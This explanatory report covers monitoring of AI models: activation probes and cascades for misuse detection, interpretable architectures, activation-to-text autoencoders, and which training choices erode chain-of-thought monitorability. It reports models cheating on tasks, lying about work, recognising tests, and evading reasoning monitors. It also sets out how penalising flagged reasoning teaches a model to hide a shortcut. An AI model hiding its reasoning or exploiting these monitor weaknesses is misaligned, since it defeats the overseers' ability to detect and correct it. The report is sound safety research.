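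The benchmarks did not measure the work that follows a model update, but Krumpl and colleagues' results suggest that this work is easy to underestimate. If a new version comes from a different training recipe, refitting the old detector may not be enough, and the team might have to choose another. Training for detection requires all of this work as well as retraining the model.

### Why the advantage of training shrinks on larger datasets

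Zhang and colleagues suggest that complicated training methods may need larger models or longer training to improve detection on ImageNet, but their experiment could not test this. When a method's developers had not published an ImageNet version, they fine-tuned a standard network for only 30 epochs, and three methods needed too much computing power to run. ISH improved detection in ten epochs, so a method does not always need long training.

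The ImageNet-1K comparison also left out training with stand-ins (outlier exposure), the most successful approach for similar anomalies on the CIFAR datasets. The researchers could not easily find stand-ins that did not overlap with the test anomalies. This omission explains only part of the change, because outlier exposure's advantage also shrank on ImageNet-200, where they did have stand-ins. There it beat the best added detector by 0.012 on similar anomalies, compared with 0.042 on CIFAR-10 and 0.073 on CIFAR-100. The cause of this shrinkage is unknown.

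The choice of score is another part of the explanation. Benchmarks often pair a training method with a simple score, such as the top probability for logit normalization, and compare it with an ordinary network that uses the strongest added detector. The results for AugMix and ISH show that training can help on ImageNet when the trained network also uses a strong detector. Whether most training methods would help in this way is untested.

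It is plausible, but not established, that the ImageNet-1K benchmark also makes added detectors look stronger than they would be on the networks people now deploy. The benchmark uses an ordinary ResNet-50, and Krumpl and colleagues measured how much worse ReAct, ASH and SCALE perform on other networks.

The geometry of the features might also matter. *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (Liu and Qin, 2023) reports that features form less distinct clusters in an ImageNet ResNet-50 than in networks trained on CIFAR-10, and that detectors based on clusters do worse on the ImageNet network. Liu and Qin's detector compensates by also using the size of the features, which tends to be greater for familiar inputs, and it runs about as fast as the top-probability monitor. If clusters are harder to form with 1,000 classes, methods that work by tightening them would help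 less. This is conjecture, but it fits Genç and colleagues' finding that tightening made detection worse with 200 classes.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of scale. ImageNet-1K has more classes than CIFAR-10, but its images are also larger, it is tested with different anomalies, and the benchmark uses a deeper network for it.

### How much of this applies to language models

A monitor that uses a language model's activations probably also depends on how training shaped them, so a developer who fine-tunes the model should test the monitor again.

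The rankings are much less likely to carry over to language models. ReAct, like ASH, was one of the best added detectors on the ResNet-50 but did much worse on vision transformers, and most language models are transformers. Krumpl and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small check on four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better for detection.

These detectors can fail even on a different task with images. Zhang and colleagues applied three simple ones to a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, using pictures of textures and places as anomalies. The AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.64, and no detector beat chance on both sets of anomalies.

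Training on very large datasets may also reduce the advantage of building detection in. DINOv2, a vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabeled images, gave better detection than an ImageNet-trained network of similar size in every test, though it was not trained for detection. Broad training might therefore provide some of the benefit that a small classifier gets from special training. This result doesn't show whether training on text has the same effect.

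The closest match in language is a classifier that sorts text into fixed categories, where outlier exposure worked well. A general-purpose language model has no such categories, and its training text is so varied that it is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar. The image benchmarks also don't test whether a method can detect an agent misbehaving on an ordinary request, because they count only unfamiliar inputs as anomalies.

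## How can a language model's internal activity be made readable to a monitor?

Monitors for a general-purpose language model usually look for something specific, such as a request for help with a weapon, because it is hard to say which inputs are unfamiliar to the model. The model's activations often contain evidence of such a request before the model writes anything. A developer can train a small classifier to detect that evidence, restructure the model so that the evidence appears in a known place, or train another model to turn activations into text.

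### What a linear probe computes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations to predict one property. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

p_t = σ(w·h_t + b)

Here h_t is the list of activations at token t, w and b are numbers that the probe learns from labeled examples, and σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. For a model with only two activations, 2 and −1, and a probe with w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum would be 1.5 and the predicted probability 0.82.

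Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer. A probe that reads all of these activations needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 21,000 times as many.

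A probe is a bolt-on monitor because it leaves the model unchanged. However, the software that runs the model still has to be designed to pass the model's activations to the probe at every token.

### Judging a reply before it is finished

Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to detect when Claude is helping someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but the monitor has to judge a reply while Claude is still writing it. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to explain how to make a nerve agent. With the usual loss, the probe would learn to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful.

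The team made two changes to the training. The probe averages its weighted sums over 16 tokens, so a single odd token can't set off an alarm. The loss then puts most of its weight on the positions with the highest averages. With z_t for the average at token t and ℓ_t for the ordinary classification loss there, the loss is:

L = the sum over t of a_t·ℓ_t, where a_t = exp(z_t) / the sum over s of exp(z_s)

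If the averages at three points in a harmful reply are −4, −3 and 2, the third point gets 99% of the weight, so the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless reply, the same rule heavily penalizes any point where the probe gives a high score for harm.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the safeguards. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, slightly more than with a classifier fine-tuned from the small language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that read fewer layers did worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did.

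### Probes first, a larger classifier second

An operator can run the probe on every exchange and send only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. This arrangement, called a cascade, can tolerate many false alarms from the probe, because each one uses some computation but does not block the user.

In Anthropic's cascade, a probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange. The final score is then 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Averaging works well because the two make different mistakes. On the attack data, the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers.

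The table compares this cascade with three earlier designs. A serious jailbreak here is a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Compute, relative to the first row | Share of real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 0.9 |
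| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The design in the last row uses about a fortieth of the compute of the one in the second row, but only part of that reduction comes from the probe. The third design had already reduced compute by a factor of 5.4, partly through newer models and faster software. Its small classifier used a third as much compute as the larger one and ran on all traffic, while the larger one ran on about 10%. Average compute per exchange was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of the larger classifier. The probe makes the first term almost zero, and it escalated only 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total to about 0.055, an eighth as much.

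The refusal figure comes from a month-long trial on real traffic. It includes refusals of any requests that really were harmful, so false alarms made up at most 0.05% of traffic. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, and at the rate in the second row, fewer than two would be expected. The probe saved a lot of computation without an obvious loss of protection, but the result doesn't show that it made the system harder to break.

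### Probes on long prompts and new attacks

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a similar system at Google DeepMind and reports more of its failures. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, over the user's prompt only, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests closely resemble ordinary security work, so false alarms are hard to avoid.

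Long prompts caused the worst failure. A basic linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage barely affects the average in a long document. Suppose a positive average indicates an attack, and ten tokens score 5 while all the others score −1. The average is 2 in a 20-token prompt but −0.94 in a 1,000-token prompt, so the probe misses the attack in the longer one. Some of the test prompts had about a million tokens.

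Taking the highest score instead of the average fixes this but gives a long prompt many more chances to cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught every long attack but also wrongly flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. As a compromise, the team prefers a probe that computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens, with learned weights, and takes the highest of these averages.

The table compares it with the basic probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier.

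| Test prompts | Basic linear probe | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11% | 7% | 14% |
| Harmless long prompts, wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Long attacks, missed | 99% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns, missed | 63% | 26% | 14% |
| Known jailbreaks, missed | 70% | 2% | 9% |
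| Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | 48% | 42% | 21% |

The preferred probe was trained only on short prompts. Training an older design on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. The preferred probe still missed a quarter of the attacks that build up over several turns, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed over 40% of attacks disguised as stories.

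Google's cascade accepts prompts with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends only the ones in between to a language model. With Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The weighting penalizes false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. A cascade also can't catch an attack that its probe scores as clearly harmless, because the prompt never reaches the second stage, so these misses matter more than the probe's average accuracy suggests.

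Google has used these findings to deploy probes in Gemini. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that both companies' systems are designed to detect misuse by people, and that neither addresses a model that learns to evade its probe during reinforcement learning. Companies have since also used probes to detect misconduct by models. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic, first with activation probes and then with a model-based reviewer, followed by automated investigations and human responders.

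### Restructuring the model

A linear probe works only if the model represents a property so that it can be recovered from a weighted sum of the model's activations, and ordinary training does not require this. Designers have tried three ways to impose more structure.

A concept-bottleneck model contains a layer in which each neuron stands for a named concept, and it computes its output from that layer. Total Activation Classifiers also fix a layer's pattern in advance, but they use random codes instead of concepts a person can read. Chung-En Sun and colleagues built concept-bottleneck language models in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024). If the neuron for "slow delivery" has a value of 3 and a weight of −0.5 for the class "positive review", it lowers that class's score by 1.5. A monitor can list every such contribution. In classifiers with roughly 125 million parameters,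 accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

Writing text takes far more information than a short list of concepts can hold, so the team used an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and placed a second set of neurons, without names, beside the named ones. An extra loss penalizes the unnamed neurons for carrying information about the named concepts, since the model could otherwise bypass the named neurons. A monitor can then directly read a neuron that represents harmful requests, and the team reports text quality close to an ordinary fine-tuned model's. But the experiments used small sets of broad concepts, and monitoring the named neurons gives no information about kinds of misconduct that nobody named.

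Weight-sparse transformers have most of their connections removed, which makes the whole computation easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand survived. They then searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and connections, that could do a given task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss. In the circuit that closes quoted text with the right mark, one neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the result to the end of the text.

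An engineer who has such a circuit knows which neurons to monitor. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of the same ability, and the team could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gradient routing keeps the usual connections but decides beforehand where the model will store a capability. Normally, every training example can change every weight. Alex Cloud and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2024 in *Gradient Routing*, apply a mask m(x) that depends on the example x. In its simplest form, the update is:

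new weights = old weights − η·m(x)·(gradient of the loss on x)

The gradient measures how each weight affects the loss, η sets the step size, and the mask multiplies each weight's gradient separately. If the mask for text about viruses is 1 for a reserved block of weights and 0 elsewhere, only that block learns from the text.

In tests on language models with 28 million and 700 million parameters, deleting the reserved block made the models much worse at the chosen subject and somewhat worse at everything else. The models also came to depend on the block for related text that nobody had labeled, which is useful because labels for dangerous text are never complete.

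A monitor could treat activity in the block as a sign that the model is using the capability. But the language-model experiments tested deleting the block, not monitoring it, and a model might produce some harmful answers without relying on the block. None of these three lines of work has compared a monitor on a restructured model with a well-trained probe on an ordinary one at the same false-positive rate. Probes also have the advantage of working on the largest models now in use.

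### Putting activations into words

Every probe, named neuron and reserved block answers a question that an engineer chose in advance. Natural language autoencoders aim to describe whatever an activation contains. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to monitor. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a short English explanation. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and produces an estimate h′ of the original activation. Training adjusts both copies to reduce:

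loss = 1 − cos(h′, h)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitudes. If an explanation omits something important, the activation should be harder to rebuild, so the verbalizer does better by including it. The monitored model stays the same.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The explanations revealed cases in which the model had recognized a test without saying so, and the auditors supported these findings with independent methods. In another test, AI agents with access to the explanations were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents with other tools.

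An auditor has time to check a doubtful explanation, but an online monitor may have to act on it at once. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, examines how much such a monitor could learn. Let Y be the answer to a question that the conversation settles, such as whether the user asked about trademarks. Let T be the transcript so far, h one activation and Z its explanation. The model computes h from T, and the verbalizer sees nothing but h, so the data-processing inequality applies at each step:

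I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; T)

An explanation of an activation can't contain more information about Y than the activation does. It gives a monitor that already has the transcript no new information about Y, although a clear sentence may be easier to use than a long document.

For facts about the model's own processing, only the first inequality is certain to hold. Activations depend on the model's weights as well as on the transcript, so they can reveal a tendency that someone reading the conversation could not detect. An overseer most needs such a tool for facts of this kind.

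### Fluent explanations can be wrong

Developers have mostly judged these autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild activations. Denamganaï proves that no such score can guarantee explanations that a reader can rely on. For example, the verbalizer could swap the words "trademark" and "copyright" in everything it writes, and the reconstructor could swap them back before rebuilding the activations. The rebuilt activations and the score would stay the same, but the explanations would mislead a reader.

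Denamganaï also cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner deliberately started an autoencoder off with implausible explanations. After training, its reconstructions captured 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a standard version. Judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, and only 7.6% of the standard version's.

To measure usefulness directly, Denamganaï tested the published autoencoders for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, on about 95 conversations each. For every conversation, a language model wrote a short true description of one aspect and then made eight false versions by changing one or two details. A monitor had to rank the true description above the false ones. With A for the share of false versions that it ranked lower, and A₀ for the same share when it received evidence from the wrong conversation, its gain is:

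gain = (A − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

The correction is needed because a monitor can sometimes spot the true description from its wording alone. If A₀ is 0.6 and A is 0.7, the gain is 25%.

A language model that read the transcript had a gain of 92% to 100%. When it read only the autoencoder's explanation, its gain was 12% on Qwen and about 25% on Gemma. Two other methods of turning activations into text did no better overall. An Activation Oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, gave a gain of 19%, and the logit lens, which lists the words an activation most directly promotes, gave at most 7%.

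The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% on Qwen. They convey the topic but lose or invent details, plausibly because training compares each reconstruction with a single activation and never requires the verbalizer to rule out a similar but false description. Denamganaï predicted the failure for this reason but has not proved that it is the cause.

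The autoencoders also did poorly at revealing whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, which the transcript alone does not settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint and then again without it, to establish whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the autoencoders' explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information.

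These tests used one activation per conversation and fairly small models, so explanations of many activations from a larger model might do better. On present evidence, a probe is better for detecting a known danger when labeled examples exist. An autoencoder's explanations can suggest problems that nobody thought to train a probe for, but someone has to confirm them by other means.

Such tools are increasingly needed because models can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor of written reasoning to read. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but as of December 2026, Lindsey's team did not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line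 of defense.

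## Which design and training choices make a language model's reasoning easier or harder to monitor?

Most advanced language models now reason in text before they answer, and a monitor can read that text without access to the model's activations. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, models that are about to cheat on a task or sabotage it often say so in their reasoning, in phrases as plain as "Let's hack". A monitor that reads such a phrase before the model acts can stop the action.

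Developers train models to reason in text because it leads to better answers, not to help monitors. In the simplest form of this training, reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so the model gets no reward for making its reasoning look innocent. The reasoning is readable because the model first learned to write from human text. A developer who changes either of these conditions, perhaps to make the model faster or more accurate, can unintentionally deprive the monitor of evidence.

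"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety", led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, gives two reasons why a model might write its plans down. The first is that it has to on hard tasks. Within a transformer, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens, but never back down to an earlier layer. The only way to return a result to the first layer is to write it as a token, which the model then reads. If a calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and each layer can do one step, then a model with 48 layers can do at most 48 steps before it has to write something. Intermediate results must therefore pass through the text at least 20 times.

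On easier tasks, a model may write out its plans only from habit. This also helps a monitor, but training can change a habit more easily than it can remove a limit of the architecture. Some misconduct needs very little thought, such as claiming to have finished a task that the model never started. Even when a model has to write down some of its reasoning, what it writes may not include the incriminating part.

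### A score for monitorability

To compare models, researchers need a number. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study from OpenAI, multiply the monitor's true-positive rate (TPR, or recall) by its true-negative rate (TNR), the share of normal cases it correctly leaves alone:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that correctly classifies 99% of each kind of case scores 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. One that guesses by coin flip scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

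F1, the usual alternative, includes precision, so it changes with how often a model misbehaves. For the monitor with both rates at 99%, F1 is 0.99 if half of the cases are misconduct and about 0.66 if 1% are. Two equally transparent models could therefore have the same g-mean² but very different F1 scores because one misbehaves less.

Scoring a monitor also requires knowing what the model actually did. This is easy in some of the team's evaluations. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated. In other evaluations, experts list every known way to solve a math problem, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer.

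Establishing why a model gave an answer is harder. Suppose a model picks option D on a multiple-choice question 25% of the time, and 85% of the time when the prompt contains a hint that D is correct. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the D answers, but nobody can tell which ones. Guan and colleagues therefore give a monitor a recall of 1 if it attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint. A monitor that attributes only half of them to the hint has a recall of 0.50 / 0.706, or about 0.71.

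Across these tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers, and monitors that saw everything did best. In the misconduct tests, the only clear cases the team found that the monitor had no way to catch were ones where the model faced missing information or broken tools and could simply lie about having done the work. This fits the argument that misconduct is hardest to detect when it requires no reasoning.

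The score has two weaknesses as a guide to choosing a monitor. It weights false alarms and misses equally, although false alarms make up most errors when misconduct is rare. It also depends on the monitor used, since a monitor that can't process French can't evaluate reasoning written in French. Comparisons between models are therefore fair only if they use the same monitor. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this easier by releasing the code for the score and most of the test data.

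### Longer reasoning and smaller models

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. Guan and colleagues found that a higher setting, which produces longer reasoning, generally makes a model easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match the ability of a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. Using the smaller model this way takes more computation and sometimes slightly reduces ability, a tradeoff they call a "monitorability tax".

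This is one of the few options for a company that rents a model and can't retrain it. The company can also ask the model follow-up questions and show the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies, which improved monitorability in many of the team's tests.

Developers often have a reason to shorten a model's reasoning, because every token takes time and computing power, and they may penalize long reasoning during training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that such a penalty could make a model leave important steps out of the text. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) provides some direct evidence of this kind of harm. It includes a model whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, though further training reversed some of the damage.

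Longer responses don't necessarily make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that allowing longer responses during reinforcement learning could reduce the gain in monitorability even when the model's performance improved. Extra text probably helps a monitor only when it contains the steps that decide the answer.

### Better pretraining

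A model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning has less need to show its work. Researchers measure this ability, called no-reasoning capability, along with controllability, which is how well a model follows instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as ending it with a certain phrase. A model with little control over its reasoning probably can't disguise it. A rise in either measure is a warning, though neither shows directly whether a monitor will catch misconduct.

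Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examined how four development choices affect these two measures:

| Choice | Measure that it can raise |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining | No-reasoning capability |
| Some changes of architecture | No-reasoning capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Controllability |
| Training on model-generated data | Controllability |

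Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Developers measure its quality by perplexity. With p_i for the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i, and N for the number of tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × the sum over i of log p_i)

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and if the probability rises to 1/6, the perplexity falls to 6.

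Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity are better at reasoning without writing it out. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that a pretrained model's perplexity correlates strongly with what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning.

This makes it hard to protect monitorability through the choice of pretraining, because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity, and developers are unlikely to give that up. But developers can measure perplexity before the later stages of training begin, so they could use it to forecast how much the model will be able to do without writing out its reasoning, and plan other monitors in time.

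### Reinforcement learning depends on what it teaches

Findings about reinforcement learning seem to conflict. Guan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the most capable models of the time. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over their reasoning, and that more training after pretraining reduced this control further. By November, Pachocki and colleagues had reported that reinforcement learning can increase this control.

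Experiments by Xiong and colleagues suggest why the direction might change. The team trained two small open models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check, and rewarded only the correctness and format of the answer. Earlier work had found that monitorability often rises early in such training even when it isn't rewarded, and the team tested whether this always happens.

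The gain in g-mean² depended heavily on the data. The table shows this gain averaged over both models and over tests on science, code and general knowledge. The middle column is the largest gain over the original model within the first 300 training steps, and the last column is any further gain over that peak by step 800.

| Training tasks | Early gain | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
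| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Math | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gain is the best result from several versions of a model, so chance makes it look somewhat larger than it is. The differences between rows are more informative. Training the larger model only on science made it harder to monitor on tests of code and of deliberate underperformance, and slightly harder even on science.

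Instruction-following tasks also helped when they came later. After 600 steps on the other tasks and 600 on following instructions, the larger model's peak score was 0.64, compared with 0.54 without the second stage. The smaller model's was 0.57, compared with 0.42. The two-stage models trained for 400 steps longer, but the later gains in the table were small, which suggests that extra steps alone would not have helped as much.

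These gains will probably carry over only to a limited extent because of what caused them. Xiong and colleagues attribute them mainly to the models giving less varied responses and paying more attention to the prompt. The models' answers did not become more dependent on their written reasoning. Most of the tests plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the reasoning reveals its influence, so a model that attends more closely to its prompt might score better without being more open about its own misconduct.

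Instruction-following data can also have the opposite effect if it trains the reasoning instead of the answer. METR (2026) fine-tuned open models on examples in which the reasoning obeyed instructions, and the models became meaningfully better at following instructions about their reasoning. This may partly explain why model-generated data raises controllability, since it can include reasoning that another model has already adapted to a request. That link is a guess, but it gives developers a reason to check what their training examples teach a model to do with its reasoning.

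Xiong and colleagues also found that monitorability was lower on harder problems, probably because the model could copy the answer from a hint instead of reasoning its way to it. If so, the finding is consistent with the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, since copying an answer is easy even when the problem is hard. A monitor can rely on this effect only when the misconduct itself is difficult, and an agent can do something simple and harmful during a difficult task.

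### Recurrent depth

Architecture determines how many sequential steps of computation a model can do before it has to write text. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped model, passes each token through the same layers several times. With L layers and T loops, the effective depth is L × T, so 48 layers and four loops give 192 layers of computation with the weights of 48. In the earlier 1,000-step calculation, this reduces the number of times results must pass through the text from 20 to five.

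Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested whether looping makes reasoning less informative in practice. They used Ouro, a family of small open models that can run with different numbers of loops. In five of the eight tasks, the prompt presented the correct answer as the user's guess. In the other three, it contained a condition that should affect the answer. The monitor judged whether the reasoning revealed that the model had relied on this information, and the score was the adjusted recall that Guan and colleagues use for hints.

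More loops made little consistent difference on five tasks. On the other three, monitorability fell when the prompt also told the model not to reveal what had decided its answer. The table gives the scores for the model with 1.4 billion parameters.

| Task | Four loops (the default) | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

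The models solved about as many problems with eight loops as with four on most tasks, and changes in accuracy did not predict changes in monitorability. Differences in reasoning length did not fully explain the drop in monitorability either. Because the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that extra loops can by themselves reduce monitorability.

However, the looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. That comparison is noisier, since the models also differ in their training data and methods. All the models in the main experiment were small, and eight loops is twice the number that Ouro normally uses. The results suggest that the amount of looping matters more than whether a model loops at all, but they don't show how much a large commercial model can loop safely.

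This became a practical question in September 2026, when press reports said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used recurrent depth. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes the dispute that followed between people who had signed the same warning a year earlier. That warning, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, names architectures that reason in activations as a threat, and its co-authors include Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

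Greenblatt's first reaction was that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. He accepted that Astra's loops appeared limited, but mainly worried that OpenAI or a competitor would keep adding loops until most of the reasoning happened in activations. Pachocki replied that the computation depth of OpenAI's current models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that he wanted to prevent a race toward models nobody can monitor.

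A factor of two is small compared with what Wang and colleagues tested, and other researchers compared it to adding some ordinary layers. That is small enough to answer the fear that Astra's reasoning is already mostly hidden, but Greenblatt's point about where the technique leads still stands, because adding loops is easier for a developer who already uses them than for one who would have to adopt a new architecture.

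### How much has monitorability declined?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the document that describes its safety tests, reports lower monitorability than in earlier models. The change in controllability is the most striking. Among pieces of reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, these shares followed the instructions about form:

| Model | Reasoning that followed the instructions |
|---|---|
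| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra also often uses fewer tokens for the same task, which gives a monitor less to read. The comparison does not capture this change because it holds length roughly constant.

Astra can also do more without writing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, with no written reasoning, it can solve math problems that would take a person around 30 minutes, far above the trend for earlier OpenAI models. AISI had little time for testing and cautioned that some of the test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the result.

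When tests pushed Astra to avoid detection, it sometimes got past monitors that read only its reasoning, but monitors that also saw its actions remained much more reliable. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it had to write out to complete a task. The architecture still seems to limit what the model can hide, but on fewer tasks than before.

The decline extends beyond one model. Since May 2026, AISI has tracked the properties that monitoring depends on in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability to include a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence, so a model can still be monitored when its reasoning becomes less informative.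 But monitors then have to rely more on the other evidence, and the tests by Guan and colleagues showed how much worse they do with actions and answers alone.

### Is greater capability the whole explanation?

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence. Korbak, who worked there at the time, wrote that neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor architectural changes caused the decline. He reported that controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, unlike in previous models, and that controllability was strongly correlated with no-reasoning capability across several generations.

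More capable models may be harder to monitor because they make fewer mistakes that they have to correct in writing, and they can do more steps without writing them out. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark in which more capable models were less monitorable.

Critics reply that the drop was larger than expected from the trend in capability, and that other things may have changed at the same time. Astra uses some recurrent depth, and its training data may include many more public discussions of how AI companies monitor reasoning. OpenAI found in March that further training reduces controllability, but this no longer held for Astra, which suggests that the training had changed. Monitorability also declined unevenly, staying almost perfect on some tests and falling on others, including tests of sabotage. One would not expect this if the model had simply become better at everything.

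The critics' argument from the trend is suggestive at best, since a few generations of models don't establish a reliable trend. The decline could also be uneven because some tests require more written reasoning than others. But capability alone seems too simple an explanation. Xiong and colleagues found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability in their small models, and the same amount of training helped or harmed monitorability depending on the data. OpenAI's later study lists architecture, model-generated data and better pretraining among the influences.

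Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining lets models do more without writing, and that they are becoming better at thinking about their own reasoning. He adds that they spend more of their time using tools and communicating with people and other AI models, and that developers have to supervise much of this communication. The distinction between ungraded reasoning and graded output is therefore becoming less clear.

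Developers can avoid whatever part of the decline in monitorability comes from data, loops and accidental pressure, but if capability is the only cause, they can keep reasoning monitorable only by limiting the model's capability. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure how much each cause contributes, partly because the company does not offer Astra's no-reasoning mode to the public.

### Why rewarding a clean report spoils the signal

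Penalizing a model during training whenever a monitor detects a plan to cheat in its reasoning can make that reasoning harder to monitor. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating, but it can also avoid it by continuing to cheat and leaving the plan out of its reasoning.

Suppose that honest work passes a coding test 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. Passing earns a reward of 1, and an alarm costs 0.8. The monitor raises an alarm in 90% of cases where the reasoning mentions the shortcut, in 10% of cases where it doesn't, and never for honest work. The average rewards are:

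| Behavior | No penalty | Penalty for alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.00 | 0.92 |

When a shortcut earns reward, training reinforces it whether or not the model mentions it in its reasoning, so the monitor can still find evidence of it there. If training also penalizes reasoning that the monitor flags, the model earns the most reward by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, which the monitor usually misses. The alarm rate falls whether the model stops taking the shortcut or only stops mentioning it, so the developer can't tell from the rate whether the model has become more honest.

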